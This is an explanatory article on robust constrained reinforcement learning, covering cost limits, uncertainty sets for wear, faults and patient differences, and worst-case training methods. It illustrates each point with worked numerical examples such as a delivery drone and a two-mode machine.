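# Robust constrained reinforcement learning for ageing and failing equipment, vehicles and medical treatment

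## Safety limits and changing dynamics: the background

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions. Engineers give each decision a score, and training adjusts the program to raise the total. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second score, for harm or risk, and sets a limit on it. Robust constrained reinforcement learning requires that limit to hold even if the machine, road or patient behaves differently from the one in training. Such differences are common because training mostly uses a simulator of healthy equipment or the records of past patients, while in practice motors wear, roads get wet, and people respond differently to the same dose of a drug.

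### Reward, cost and limit

*Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Miao and Zou, 2022) gives the example of a drone that runs out of battery and crashes because the model used to train it did not match the real world. The drone's *state* is everything about the present that affects what happens next, such as its position and speed, the wind, and the charge left in the battery. Its *action* is the command to the rotors. The *policy* is the rule, often a neural network, that chooses an action from what the system observes. The *transition dynamics* are the probabilities of each next state given the present state and action. For example, they include the probability that the drone will be two metres further on after one second of a given thrust in a given wind.

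The *reward* is a number that the engineers attach to each step, perhaps a large one for a delivered parcel and a small deduction for every second in the air. A *discount factor*, written γ and between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. A reward t steps ahead counts γ^t times as much as the same reward now, so with γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent as much. All of this together is called a Markov decision process (MDP). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the drone got there. Training runs the policy many times, usually in a simulator, and adjusts the network's parameters to favour the actions that led to higher discounted totals.

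A *cost* is another number at each step, and the *cost limit* is the most of it that the engineers allow. For the drone, the cost could be the charge drawn and the limit could be the battery's capacity minus a reserve. Adding a cost and a limit to an MDP gives a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP):

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{p}\big[r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\cdots\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{p}\big[c_0+\gamma c_1+\gamma^2 c_2+\cdots\big]\le \beta$$

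Here π is the policy, p the transition dynamics and β the cost limit, while r and c are the reward and cost at each step, with steps numbered from 0. 𝔼 is the expected value, the average over many runs. A policy that satisfies the inequality is *feasible*. Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues (2020) use this form of the constraint in *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*. Wang and colleagues instead require a "utility" to stay above a threshold, which is the same condition with the signs flipped.

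The limit applies to an average, so a policy can be feasible even if one flight in fifty ends in a forced landing. Discounting is also a poor fit for some costs. With γ = 0.99, charge drawn 100 steps into the flight counts about a third as much as charge drawn at take-off, though it drains the battery just as fast. Finally, the formula contains only one set of dynamics, p, so a policy that is feasible under p may exceed the limit under different dynamics.

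### Why a limit is not a penalty

A simpler approach would be to drop the limit and subtract the cost from the reward, using a weight fixed in advance. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated environments for testing safe learning, came with the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the fine is fixed and the pay is high enough, reckless driving earns more than careful driving. With a limit, the engineers choose an acceptable collision rate, and the training algorithm raises the fine until the car meets it, so nobody has to guess the fine.

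The right penalty weight is hard to guess. In an experiment in *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), a simulated four-legged robot earned reward for running in a wide circle but incurred a cost for leaving a narrower safe area. With a penalty weight of 1, the learned policies incurred massive costs, and with a weight of 5, they never learned to earn any reward.

It is tempting to reply that the right weight must lie somewhere between 1 and 5. Sometimes no weight works. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) gives an example with two states, left and right, in which only the first step counts. On the left, the system can stay, scoring zero, or move right, scoring +1 for reward and −1 for safety. On the right it can only stay, scoring +1 for both. The average safety score must not fall below zero. Suppose three runs in four start on the left:

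- Always moving gives an average safety score of −0.5, which breaks the limit.
- Never moving keeps the limit and earns an average reward of 0.25.
- Moving one time in three brings the safety score to exactly zero and earns 0.5, the best result the limit permits.

The two scores can be merged by adding λ times the safety score to the reward. A move is then worth 1 − λ and staying is worth 0, so always moving is best when λ is below 1, and never moving is best when λ is above 1. When λ is exactly 1, every policy scores the same, so the merged score gives no reason to choose the one that moves a third of the time. The same post acknowledges that a policy that chooses at random is hard to defend in applications such as autonomous driving, where someone has to account for each decision.

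Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, prove a similar failure for a one-variable problem without randomness. They also argue that limits improve accountability, because an outsider can check a limit and relaxing it visibly changes the problem. Lowering a penalty weight also relaxes the requirement but can pass for routine tuning. They accept penalties for soft preferences, and their criticism does not cover methods that penalise only the amount by which a cost exceeds its limit. However, *CSPO* (2026) notes that smooth penalties of this type typically match the constrained problem exactly only as the weight goes to infinity, and that large weights make training noisy and the resulting behaviour overcautious.

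### What changes after training

Gradual wear is the most familiar change. A worn robot joint usually still moves, but it may produce less torque, track its target less accurately, respond more slowly or work only intermittently, according to *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation* (2026). An actuator is a part that turns commands into force or motion, such as a motor. Because the wear is gradual, there is in principle time to notice it and respond.

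Equipment can fail suddenly as well as gradually. *Privileged Critic Training Enables Sensor-Free Thruster Fault Adaptation in End-to-End RL* (2026), which deals with robots that move by thrusters, lists an actuator that dies mid-task, a propeller that slowly loses thrust as organisms grow on it, and a valve that jams partly open. Several of these faults can happen at once. A failure can also be so severe that no feasible policy remains. For example, a drone with a dead rotor may be unable to finish its delivery on its remaining charge, in which case it makes sense to work out how to land instead.

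Operating conditions can change even when every part works properly. For example, the road may be wet, the parcel heavier than usual, or the battery cold. Unlike wear, these changes often reverse within hours, so a policy that adapted to yesterday's weather may be wrong for today's.

In medical treatment, a policy can be wrong about the dynamics even if nothing has changed, because patients differ. A policy fitted to the records of many patients has, in effect, learned a blend of their dynamics, which may not match the next patient's. If one unit of insulin lowers that patient's blood glucose twice as far as it did for the typical person in the data, a dosing rule that keeps the average risk within the limit can put her well over it from the first day.

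### Faults in the dynamics and faults in the observation

The faults in those examples all change what happens after an action, but other faults corrupt the information the policy uses to choose an action.

| | Fault in the dynamics | Fault in the observation |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | A worn knee motor gives less torque than the policy commands | A joint-angle sensor has slipped and reads five degrees off |
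| Car | Worn tyres lengthen the stopping distance on a wet road | Dirt on a camera lens hides a pedestrian |
| Patient | An infection weakens the effect of each unit of insulin | A glucose sensor reads too low |

In the CMDP, a dynamics fault changes p, while an observation fault leaves p unchanged but gives the policy incorrect information about the true state. Observation faults can be harder to detect. If a glucose sensor reads low, an automatic pump gives too little insulin and the patient's glucose rises, but a cost computed from that sensor still looks acceptable.

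Researchers do not always separate changes in the dynamics from sensor errors. Mankowitz and colleagues list both wear and tear and uncalibrated sensors as effects that disturb the dynamics. This can work if the sensor is treated as part of the environment, so that "state" means the reading, but harm depends on the patient's glucose, not on the reading. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark with over sixty simulated tasks, separates disruptions to the observed state, the reward, the action and the environment. A weak motor could count as a disrupted action under that scheme. This makes little difference for a CMDP, because p gives the next state that follows each *command*, which already includes the effect of the motor's response.

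A dynamics fault can also go unobserved. *FT-WBC* (2026), a controller for legged robots that also handle objects, assumes the robot has no sensor for actuator faults. It therefore uses an extra network, trained to estimate the probability of a fault in each of twelve leg joints from the robot's sensing of its own body.

### How a limit that held in training breaks

An example with invented numbers, ignoring discounting, shows how small changes can push the drone past its safety limit. The battery holds 100 units and the cost limit is 90, which keeps 10 in reserve. In the simulator, the delivery takes 300 seconds at 0.3 units a second, which uses 90 units, exactly the limit. A year later, the worn propellers draw 8 per cent more power and, because they also produce less thrust, the trip takes 5 per cent longer. The two increases multiply, so the delivery now needs 0.324 × 315, or about 102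 units, and the battery runs out before the drone lands.

If flying faster earns more reward and uses more charge, training will push the policy to use all the charge that the limit allows, which is why the policy was on the limit. *Constrained Policy Optimization* reports costs that track the limit almost exactly in its simpler tasks, and rightly counts this as success, since staying further below the limit would give up reward. But a policy on the limit has no margin if p changes. The fine from the car example doesn't help either, because the algorithm usually stops adjusting it when training ends.

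Changed dynamics also take the system into states it seldom visited in training, where training has done little to correct the network's choices. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot whose preferred action is the better one when its equipment is ideal but uses a lot of energy once the equipment has aged.

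This can happen even when nothing wears out. Russel, Benosman and colleagues (2022) point out in *Lyapunov Robust Constrained-MDPs for Sim2Real Transfer Learning* that a simulator is inaccurate by definition, because it rests on approximations and on incomplete measurement of the real system. Models fitted to past data have a similar weakness. Iyengar (2002) observed in *Robust dynamic programming* that analysts usually estimate transition probabilities from such data, ignore the statistical error, and compute a policy that is quite sensitive to it.

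A simple remedy is a stricter limit. If the engineers had trained the drone to use at most 79 units, the worn version would have stayed just under 90, assuming the same percentage increases. *Constrained Policy Optimization* builds in this kind of margin by constraining an overestimate of the cost, though it does so to absorb approximation errors during training. The right margin is hard to choose because how much the cost rises with wear depends on the policy. Weak propellers may barely raise the cost of a policy that flies low and slow, but may raise it a lot for one that climbs steeply. A single margin for both would be either too strict for the first, which loses reward, or too loose to protect the second. Avoiding this requires evaluating each candidate policy under the altered dynamics.

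### Two lines of research and their meeting

The theory of cost limits and the theory of uncertain dynamics developed separately. The standard text on cost limits is Eitan Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999). *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* credits the book with several of the basic theorems. Altman's methods for finding the best policy include linear programming, a well-understood technique for optimising under linear constraints. The dynamics in this line of work are fixed.

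Work on uncertain dynamics goes back at least to 1973, when Satia and Lave confined the transition probabilities to a prescribed set instead of assuming exact values. According to Iyengar, these early methods needed at least ten times as much computation as ordinary planning and offered no way to build the set from data. Two efforts in the early 2000s addressed both problems. Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, gave an algorithm whose solution is robust to errors in the estimated probabilities; they had also applied the idea to routing aircraft. Iyengar independently gave conditions under which step-by-step planning against the worst case is mathematically justified. Both showed that using sets built from statistical confidence regions adds only modest computation. Their journal articles appeared in 2005 and remain the usual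 citations for robust planning, but neither included a safety limit.

*Robust Constrained-MDPs* (Russel, Benosman and Van Baar, 2020) brought safety limits and uncertain dynamics together. It proposed that a policy should perform well and stay within its cost limit even under the worst dynamics in an uncertainty set, the range of possible dynamics the policy must be safe under. The main motive was to move policies from simulators to real machines. A small experiment on a stock-ordering problem compared an ordinary policy, a robust policy without a limit, and a robust policy with one. It did not include a policy with a limit but no robustness, so it cannot show whether robustness helps to keep the limit.

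Mankowitz and colleagues at DeepMind reached much the same formulation that year through work on physical control, and tested it on simulated robots with altered bodies. To their knowledge, nobody had yet investigated how a mismatch between training and deployment affects a policy's ability to satisfy its constraints. The field has grown only a little since then. Ma and colleagues still called it relatively underexplored in 2025, and *Fuz-RL* (2026) starts from essentially the same problem, with a limit on cost and a set of possible dynamics around a nominal model.

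## Writing wear, faults and patient differences as a worst-case limit

A robust constrained Markov decision process (RCMDP) keeps the states, actions, reward, cost and limit of a CMDP, but replaces the single transition dynamics p with an uncertainty set 𝒫:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{p\in\mathcal P}\ \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{p}\big[r_0+\gamma r_1+\cdots\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{p\in\mathcal P}\ \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{p}\big[c_0+\gamma c_1+\cdots\big]\le \beta$$

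The left side of the inequality is the worst-case cost, so a feasible policy stays within the limit under every p in the set. Wang and colleagues point out that the value of the best policy is also a lower bound on the reward it will earn under any of these p. Neither guarantee covers dynamics outside the set.

The dynamics that minimise the reward can differ from those that maximise the cost. For a delivery drone, a headwind may delay deliveries the most, while an ageing battery may reduce the charge the most. The formula evaluates the reward and the cost each under its own worst case, even if no single drone would ever face both.

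### A machine with a slow and a fast mode

An example with invented numbers shows how the uncertainty set affects a policy. A machine runs in slow or fast mode, and each step has a small chance of an incident, which has a cost of 1 and ends the run.

| Chance of an incident per step | New machine | Worn machine |
|---|---|---|
| Slow mode | 0.005 | 0.02 |
| Fast mode | 0.02 | 0.05 |

Let q be the chance of an incident at each step, and let the discount factor be 0.9. At each step, either an incident happens or the run continues with the same expected cost ahead, discounted by one step. The expected cost C therefore satisfies C = q + (1 − q) × 0.9 × C, which gives C = q/(0.1 + 0.9q). C is also the chance of an incident in a run that has a one-in-ten chance of ending for ordinary reasons after each step.

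Always running fast has a cost of 0.17 on a new machine and 0.34 on a worn one. This policy therefore meets a cost limit of 0.25 in a CMDP built on the new machine, but wear will later push its cost well over the limit.

If the uncertainty set includes both conditions, the policy must keep the cost within 0.25 even on a worn machine, which requires q to be at most 0.0323. A policy that picks fast mode at random on a share x of steps has q = 0.02 + 0.03x on a worn machine, so x can be at most 41 per cent. On a new machine that policy costs only 0.10, which leaves most of the allowance unused and makes the policy more conservative than a new machine requires. If a fast step earns 2 and a slow step earns 1, the robust policy collects 12.8 on a new machine, about a quarter less than the 16.9 from always running fast.

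### The shape of the set

The simplest way to write an uncertainty set is to list a few known conditions, as in this example. More often, researchers start from the nominal model and include all next-state probabilities within a radius ρ of it. *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* (Ganguly, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) defines its set this way for every state and action. The way distance is measured determines which physical changes the set can represent.

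| Set | What it admits | Changes it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | The nominal dynamics with probability 1 − δ, and anything at all with probability δ | Sudden breakdowns, such as a seized motor |
| Total variation | Up to ρ of probability moved from any outcomes to any others | Faults of unknown type but limited frequency |
| Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence | Outcomes reweighted, as long as the average of log(p/p₀) under the new probabilities p stays within ρ, where p₀ is nominal | Known failures that become more common with age |
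| Wasserstein distance | Probability moved, at a charge that grows with how far it moves | Small shifts, such as an arm that stops 2 mm short |
| Parameter ranges | Every simulator with, say, motor strength between 70 and 100 per cent | Wear, payload, road grip, sensitivity to insulin |

A KL set can make a rare outcome common but cannot introduce one that has probability zero in the nominal model. If a robot's knee never locks in the simulator, no KL radius protects against a locked knee. Ganguly and colleagues assume a similar restriction for their convergence proof, because an algorithm that samples only from the nominal model never visits the states that follow an event with zero probability in that model.

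In the two-mode machine, the shape of the uncertainty set determines whether any policy is feasible. The nominal model is the new machine, and the radius for each shape is the smallest that lets fast mode reach its worn value of 0.05, so both sets give the same protection in fast mode. Under total variation this radius is 0.03, which also lets slow mode rise from 0.005 to 0.035, far above its true worn value of 0.02. Even always running slowly then has a worst-case cost of 0.27, so no policy is feasible. Under KL divergence the radius is about 0.016, slow mode rises only to 0.022, and the policy may run fast on 36 per cent of steps. A separate radius for each mode would avoid the infeasibility under total variation, if the engineers had the data to set it.

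Wasserstein sets need a measure of distance between states. For a robot arm, this can be the difference in position. A hospital patient's states have no such obvious scale, so someone has to decide whether kidney failure is "further" from health than pneumonia. Parameter ranges are the easiest sets to check, since a technician can measure a motor's strength on a test bench. However, one parameter usually affects many states at once, which makes the worst case harder to compute.

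### Computing the worst-case cost

Let V(s) be the worst-case cost from state s onwards, and let 𝒫(s,a) be the possible next-state probabilities after action a in state s. The robust Bellman equation relates each state's cost to the costs of the states that may follow:

$$V(s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\ \max_{p\in\mathcal P(s,a)}\ \sum_{s'}p(s')\big[c(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\big]$$

To solve the equation, an algorithm starts with V = 0 everywhere, computes the right side, uses the result as the new V, and repeats. The discount factor guarantees that the values converge. For always running fast on the two-mode machine, the first three updates give 0.05, 0.093 and 0.129, and the values converge to 0.345.

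The maximum inside the equation is often easy to find. For a contamination set, it is 1 − δ times the nominal average cost plus δ times the highest cost of any outcome anywhere. For total variation, the algorithm moves ρ of probability from the lowest-cost outcomes to the highest-cost one. KL sets have a closed-form solution, which Ganguly and colleagues estimate from samples of the nominal model alone. Engineers therefore don't need a simulator of a worn machine, but the method doesn't check whether the set resembles one.

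### Rectangular sets and the worn part that stays worn

The robust Bellman equation is valid if the set of possible dynamics is *rectangular*, meaning that the worst dynamics for one state and action can be chosen without restricting the choice for any other. The search over all possible dynamics then splits into a small separate problem for each state and action (*Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*, 2026). *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) explains why this works by imagining an opponent who picks the dynamics to hurt the policy. If the opponent can choose freely in each state, those choices are the actions of a second MDP, which ordinary planning methods can solve.

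Without rectangularity, even evaluating one fixed policy can be NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves all large cases in a reasonable time. The proof that Grand-Clément adapts from Goh and coauthors uses a map of towns and roads. A traveller moves at random and earns 1 on each step spent in the home town. An opponent picks the probability of taking each road, but the probabilities of arriving at each town must sum to 1, as must those of leaving it, so the choice at one town limits the choices at others. The opponent wants to keep the traveller away from home, and the best possible result is a tour that visits every other town once before returning. Computing the worst case would therefore reveal whether such a tour exists, which is NP-hard to decide.

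*Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) notes that even approximating the answer is NP-hard for general sets. *Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) traces the hardness result to a 2013 theorem by Wiesemann and colleagues about flat-sided sets with no rectangular structure. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) shows that the theorem does not cover coupled sets bounded by a common family of norms, and proposes an efficient evaluation method for them.

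Most researchers accept rectangularity because it makes computation easier, but it can make policies much too cautious. Suppose a wheeled robot has one weak motor, either the left or the right, and its route has ten left turns and ten right turns. A weak left motor raises the chance of a skid on each left turn from 0.002 to 0.01, and a weak right motor does the same on right turns. Whichever motor is weak, the robot can expect 0.12 skids per trip. A rectangular set allows the left motor to be weak on every left turn and the right motor to be weak on every right turn, which raises the expected number to 0.2. If the limit is 0.15, the trip is safe, but the rectangular calculation rules it out. The two-mode machine avoids this problem because the worn condition is worse in both modes, so the opponent would choose it in both even without rectangularity.

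A worn motor also stays worn. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026) treats as a separate modelling choice whether the opponent must fix the dynamics once or can change them over time. Grand-Clément shows that the worst case is the same either way for a rectangular set and a policy that depends only on the current state, but differs when the policy can also depend on what happened earlier.

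In one of Grand-Clément's examples, one action leads to a rewarded state and the other to a worthless one. The set contains two models, which differ in which action leads to which state. A policy without memory can do no better than choose at random at every visit, but one with memory can choose at random once, see where it ends up, and then repeat or switch. At a discount factor of 0.9, Grand-Clément's formulas give a worst-case return of 4.3 with memory and 2.4 without. If the opponent may swap the models at every visit, memory gives no advantage. Training against that kind of opponent therefore gives no incentive to find out which motor is weak, although for a lasting fault this would be the most useful thing to know.

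One type of set between the two extremes lets many states share a few uncertain factors, such as a single distribution for what happens when a wheel slips. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* lists these "r-rectangular" sets among the remedies for overly conservative policies, but Grand-Clément's analysis suggests that their benefit is limited. If the reward does not depend on the next state, the most harmful kind of slip is the same wherever the robot started. An opponent free to vary the slip by state would still choose that kind everywhere, so the worst case is no milder than under the corresponding rectangular set. If the reward does depend on the next state, the problem can be NP-hard even with a single shared factor.

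Another set allows the opponent only a fixed number of departures from the nominal dynamics in each run. This suits a valve that sticks now and then, but not a worn bearing, which affects every step. The policy also needs a count of the departures so far, and Grand-Clément questions how that count could be inferred from the sequence of states alone.

### When the policy causes the wear

So far the uncertainty set has been the same whatever the policy does. But real wear depends on use, and running fast wears a machine out sooner. The natural way to model this is to add a health variable to the state and let its chance of declining at each step depend on the action. The uncertainty set then has to cover only what remains unknown, such as the exact rate of decline. If sensors can measure health, as they can for some robot joints, the policy can also respond to it. On the two-mode machine, the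 policy could run fast all the time while the machine is new, with no loss of reward, and 41 per cent of the time once it is worn.

However, discounting can hide this kind of wear. Suppose each fast step has a 0.005 chance of turning a new machine into a worn one. Always running fast, starting with a new machine, then has a discounted cost of 0.176, barely more than the 0.169 if the machine never wore out. On average the machine is worn after 200 steps, and its cost from then on is 0.34. A discount factor of 0.9 gives almost no weight to anything that far ahead, so engineers who check the limit only at the start will approve a policy that later breaks it. They need to apply the limit starting from every level of health.

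The same problem arises in a fleet whose machines have different amounts of wear. Tercan and Ozay (2025) stress in *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* that the best policy for a CMDP depends on the mix of starting states, whereas an ordinary MDP has a policy that is best from every starting state. If the limit applies to the fleet's average cost, always running fast stays feasible until about 46 per cent of the machines are worn, even though each worn machine's cost is already 0.34. A limit on the average cost across patients has the same weakness.

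Tercan and Ozay note that a policy can handle any mix of starting states if it takes the starting state into account, but finding it means solving a separate problem for each one. They also offer a check that takes less computation, in which an operator uses the solution for one mix to compute an upper limit on the reward any policy could earn under another. If the current policy is close to that limit and still feasible, there is little point in solving the problem again.

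### Who sets the size of the set

Ganguly and colleagues describe the cost limit as user-defined and the radius as the largest perturbation possible. Someone has to supply both numbers, and the result can be very sensitive to them. If the worn two-mode machine had incident rates of 0.025 and 0.06 instead of 0.02 and 0.05, the permitted share of fast running would fall from 41 to 21 per cent. If its slow mode reached 0.033, no policy would be feasible. The limit is a judgement about acceptable harm, so whoever is responsible for that harm should set it, whether an operator, a clinician or a regulator. The radius is a factual claim about how large the perturbations can be, and evidence can show it to be wrong.

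Grand-Clément describes building the set of possible dynamics from past data, using confidence intervals around the observed transition frequencies. The intervals are wider for transitions that are rarely seen. If the set has a 95 per cent chance of containing the true dynamics, the policy's worst-case guarantee holds with at least 95 per cent probability.

A confidence interval accounts for sampling error but not for change, so more data from new machines can improve the estimate for those machines while weakening the protection against wear. Suppose engineers record 200 incidents in 10,000 fast steps on new machines. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the incident rate runs from about 0.017 to 0.023, which excludes the worn machine's rate of 0.05. With only 2 incidents in 100 steps, the interval extends up to about 0.07 and includes the worn machine's rate.

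To cover wear, the engineers need data from worn parts, from bench tests or maintenance records, for example. They can also use a maintenance rule to keep machines within the set. If technicians inspect motors often enough and replace every one that falls below 70 per cent of its rated strength, a range of 70 to 100 per cent describes the machines in service. Replacement is not an option for patients, so the set has to reflect how individuals differ, including types of patient who are rare in the records, or the system needs a way to recognise patients outside the set.

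*Fuz-RL* divides the uncertainty set into nested levels of increasing radius, which separates mild departures from severe ones.

### What the limit should apply to

The RCMDP formula limits the expected total cost, but several other quantities may matter more. The following example compares three policies without discounting. Policy A incurs a cost of 0.1 on each of 20 steps in every run. Policy B incurs a cost of 2 on one step in every run. Policy C incurs no cost in 49 runs out of 50, but in the remaining run it incurs a cost of 5 on each of 20 steps.

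| | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Chance that the total exceeds 10 | 0 | 0 | 2% |
| Average total in the worst 5% of runs | 2 | 2 | 40 |
| Highest cost on any step | 0.1 | 2 | 5 |

A limit on the expected total does not distinguish between them. It suits harm that accumulates and averages out, such as energy use over many trips. A limit on the probability of a violation suits unacceptable events, such as a collision, but it does not measure how bad the violation is, so policy C would score the same if its bad runs totalled 1,000.

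The average over the worst runs, called the conditional value at risk (CVaR), does take severity into account. It is also a kind of worst case. Grand-Clément sets out the standard result, restated here for costs, that CVaR at 5 per cent equals the highest expected cost an opponent could cause by making any run up to 20 times as likely, with the probabilities still summing to 1. For policy C, the opponent raises the chance of a bad run from 2 to 40 per cent, so the CVaR is 40 per cent of 100, or 40. As with the KL set, though, this opponent can only reweight runs that are already possible, so a CVaR limit computed on a simulator of healthy equipment guards only against bad luck with healthy equipment. To guard against wear as well, the limit has to hold for the highest CVaR across the uncertainty set.

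The peak, the highest cost on any step, matters when one moment does the damage, as when a joint snaps under load or blood glucose falls low enough to cause a seizure. Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, combine a peak limit with an uncertainty set. In its strict form, their constraint says that no state the policy can reach may have a cost above the limit. This is hard to evaluate, so they replace it with a recursive formula:

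$$V(s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\Big[(1-\gamma)\,c(s,a)+\gamma\max\big\{c(s,a),\ \mathbb{E}_{p}[V(s')]\big\}\Big]$$

At each step, the formula keeps the larger of the present cost and the expected peak still to come. The highest V from any starting state, under any dynamics in the set, must stay within the limit. Because of the expectation, this is weaker than a true peak limit, and the two coincide only when nothing is random. A two-state example in the paper makes the difference plain. One action costs nothing and ends the run, the other costs 0.5 and continues it, and the limit is 0.4. The formula accepts a policy that takes the costly action 80 per cent of the time, so at least four runs in five contain a step above the limit. (The paper uses the example to show that peak limits can leave a duality gap, a difficulty for training.)

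Mukhopadhyay and colleagues tested their method on two simulated tasks. They approximated the worst case by adding to the learned cost estimate a term that grows with the radius and with the size of the estimating network's weights. They also varied gravity at random during training.

In CartPole, a cart moves along a track to keep a pole upright and is supposed to stay within 1 unit of the centre. The cost is the distance from the centre whenever that exceeds 1, or 10 if the run ends early, and the cost limit is 2. A cart 1.5 units out has left the stated safe region without breaking the limit. The gravity noise had a scale of 0.5 in training and 2.0 in testing. The robust method had a peak cost of zero in the test, while a conventional method that adds the constraint to its objective with a multiplier broke the limit. A version trained with the same objective as the robust method, but with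 constant gravity, also stayed below the limit. In this task, robust training widened the safety margin but was not needed to stay within the limit.

HalfCheetah is a simulated two-legged runner. Its cost is the amount by which the largest joint torque exceeds 0.5, and the limit is 0.1. Here the noise was 2.0 in training and 1.5 in testing. The robust method stayed within the limit and earned the highest reward of the four methods. But the cost depends only on the torque that the policy commands. Simply capping every command at 0.6 would satisfy the limit in any gravity, so the task is a weak test of whether a policy stays within its limit when the dynamics change.

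In both tasks, the researchers changed gravity but left the equipment undamaged. Gravity noise affects the whole body and is as likely to make the task easier as harder, whereas wear usually weakens one joint and gets worse with time. To test for wear, they would need to reduce the force the cart receives for each command, or weaken one of the runner's joints, and then check the peak again.

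## Why worst-case limits are hard to train for, and the algorithms that do it

The usual way to train a policy for a CMDP is to penalize cost and adjust the penalty until the policy meets the limit, like the rising fine in the car example. This can fail with an uncertainty set, because the worst case for the reward may differ from the worst case for the cost. Some researchers have tried to repair the penalty method, and others have replaced it.

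### Putting a price on cost

The price is a number λ, known as a *multiplier*. Let R(π) be the expected discounted reward of policy π and C(π) its expected discounted cost. The priced score of the policy is

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=R(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(C(\pi)-\beta\big)$$

where β is the cost limit. Training repeats two steps:

1. Hold λ fixed and change the policy to raise L.
2. Raise λ if the cost is above the limit. Lower it, though never below zero, if the cost is below the limit.

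This is the *primal-dual* method. The policy is the primal variable and λ is the dual variable.

When the two-mode machine is worn, always running fast earns 13.8 at a cost of 0.34, and always running slowly earns 8.5 at a cost of 0.17. The limit on cost is 0.25. With a Lagrange multiplier of 20, running fast has the higher score but breaks the limit, so the multiplier rises. With a multiplier of 40, running slowly has the higher score and stays below the limit, so the multiplier falls. At about 30.3, both policies and every mixture of them score 10.9. The best feasible policy, which runs fast on 41 per cent of steps, earns exactly that amount.

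Two properties of a CMDP make this work. First, with λ fixed, L is the score of an ordinary MDP with reward r − λc at each step, apart from a constant, so any standard algorithm can maximise it. Second, the duality gap is zero, which means that at the right λ the maximum of L equals the best reward that the limit allows.

Wang and colleagues trace the zero gap to the policy's *visitation distribution*, the discounted share of time it spends in each state taking each action. Reward and cost are both weighted sums over these shares. The distributions of all policies form a convex set, so any blend of two policies' distributions can be produced by a single policy. A plot of the best reward against the permitted cost is therefore concave, and a straight line of slope λ can touch it at the limit without crossing it. The proof also requires at least one policy whose cost is strictly below the limit,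 which is called Slater's condition.

This is consistent with the earlier left-and-right example, where every policy ties at a weight of 1. The tied score is 0.5, the best reward the limit permits, so the multiplier gives the right value without identifying the right policy.

### When reward and cost have different worst cases

In an RCMDP, R becomes the worst-case reward and C the worst-case cost. For the two-mode machine, the worn condition lowers the reward and raises the cost of every policy, so the RCMDP is the same as a CMDP on the worn machine. Engineers who know that one condition in the set is the worst for both reward and cost under every policy can train on that condition with the ordinary method.

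Otherwise, L combines a reward computed under one set of dynamics with a cost computed under another, so it is no longer the worst-case score of any single merged reward. Ganguly and colleagues point out that, even with λ fixed, robust step-by-step planning cannot find the policy with the highest L. Planning with the merged reward r − λc would make the opponent use the same dynamics for both, and the resulting score would be too optimistic.

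The worst dynamics also change with the policy. Wang and colleagues construct an example in which the policies' visitation distributions, each taken under that policy's worst dynamics, do not form a convex set. The usual proof of a zero duality gap requires convexity, so it does not apply here, though this does not by itself show that a gap exists.

The worst-case dynamics depend on the policy, so each training step can also change them. Russel et al. and Mankowitz et al. estimated the worst-case scores and then applied an ordinary policy update. Wang et al. object that such an update ignores this change, so it may not improve the worst case at all.

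### A duality gap in two states

Ma and colleagues used an example with two states and two actions to settle whether a gap can exist. The states are abstract, but they could stand for a robot that is either working or charging. While working, the robot can carry on or try to dock. Docking fails with probability p, in which case the robot keeps working. If it succeeds, the robot charges for one step and then returns to work. The uncertainty set contains every p from 0.25 to 0.75, and the discount factor is 0.5.

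Each working step earns 1, and each charging step adds 1 to a charging total. Suppose the worst-case charging total must be at least 0.1. If the robot tries to dock with probability x at each working step, its worst-case totals are

$$\text{work}=\frac{16}{8+3x},\qquad \text{charging}=\frac{2x}{8+x}$$

No real dock is the worst case for both work and charging. The robot does the least work when docking usually succeeds (p = 0.25), because docking then takes it away from its job most often, and it charges least when docking usually fails (p = 0.75).

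| Chance of trying to dock | Worst-case work | Worst-case charging |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (never) | 2 | 0 |
| 0.421 | 1.727 | 0.1 |
| 1 (always) | 1.455 | 0.222 |

The best feasible policy in this family tries to dock with probability 8/19, or 0.421, and earns 1.727. The multiplier method scores each policy by its work plus λ times its charging above 0.1. Never docking scores 2 − 0.1λ, and always trying scores 1.455 + 0.122λ. For every λ, one of these two policies has the highest score. They tie at λ = 27/11, about 2.45, where both score 1.755. At any other λ the higher of the two scores is greater, so the dual value, which is the minimum of the highest score over λ, is 1.755. The duality gap is 3/110, or about 0.027.

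The gap is less than 2 per cent of the reward, but as λ rises past 27/11, the highest-scoring policy switches from never charging to trying to dock at every opportunity. The policy that tries to dock 42 per cent of the time never has the highest score.

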